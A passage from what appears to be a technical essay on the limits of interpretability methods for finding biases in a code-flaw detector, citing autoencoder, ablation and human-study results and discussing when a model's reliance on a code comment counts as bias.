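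A method may also miss a bias entirely, leaving no candidate to test. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. Each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Names from a single project would be rare in most code collections, so an autoencoder could represent the data fairly well and still have no feature for them.

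An analysis may also miss a bias because the model uses the same information in two ways. *The Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing because the other still works, so an analyst who switched them off one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output. Similarly, if a detector has two groups of neurons that respond to `buf`, removing either group alone might have no effect, but renaming the variable in the program would affect both groups.

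People can also overlook a bias that an explanation could have shown them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on an added text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

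| Explanation shown | Normal model, cues unknown | Biased model, cues unknown | Normal model, cues known | Biased model, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject a biased model, and that only the scores for named concepts led informed participants to reject it. This is true of the medians, but the explanations had some use. With pixel maps or concept scores, uninformed participants rated the biased model one point lower than the normal one. Without an explanation, they rated both at 4. The explanations seem to have made them less confident in the biased model, even though they didn't find the fault.

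The pixel maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to images given to a normal model, the maps often highlighted it, although the tag hardly affected the model's answers. Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect than tags or stripes. A project's coding style is probably more like the blur, since it is spread across many lines and no single token stands out.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Both papers concern explanations of individual predictions, not clusters or sparse features, so they are indirect evidence about whether an analyst would notice a bias in a list of 350 clusters. Szablewski and colleagues' automated investigator rarely identified behaviours that came from a model's original training, even with help from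 hidden states.

### When people disagree about a real dependence

Some disputes remain after every check. Suppose a detector's average score for functions with the comment `TODO: check length` falls by 12 points when the analyst deletes the comment. The drop appears in several corpora and with every seed, and deleting other comments does not change the score. The model clearly depends on the comment, which does not affect what the program does.

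Someone who certifies software could reasonably call the detector's use of the comment a bias, because its output should depend on the program's behaviour, and a developer could make unsafe code look safer by deleting the comment. A security team with ten thousand functions to review might want the detector to use the comment, because a programmer who writes one like it often knows that the check is missing. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data. The comment is not spurious by that definition. Like Eisenstein, they leave the final judgment to people who know the subject.

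More measurements can narrow the disagreement. The analyst could check whether such comments predict flaws in new projects, and how many flaws the detector misses in functions without them. If it misses many, the security team may change its mind. But if the comments help the team find more flaws and also make the detector easy to deceive, whether to call the detector's reliance on them a bias depends on which effect matters more for the job, and a statistical test can't determine that. The analyst can at least state the standard for bias before running the tests. Otherwise, the analyst could easily see the results first and then choose a standard that makes the most striking dependence count as a bias.
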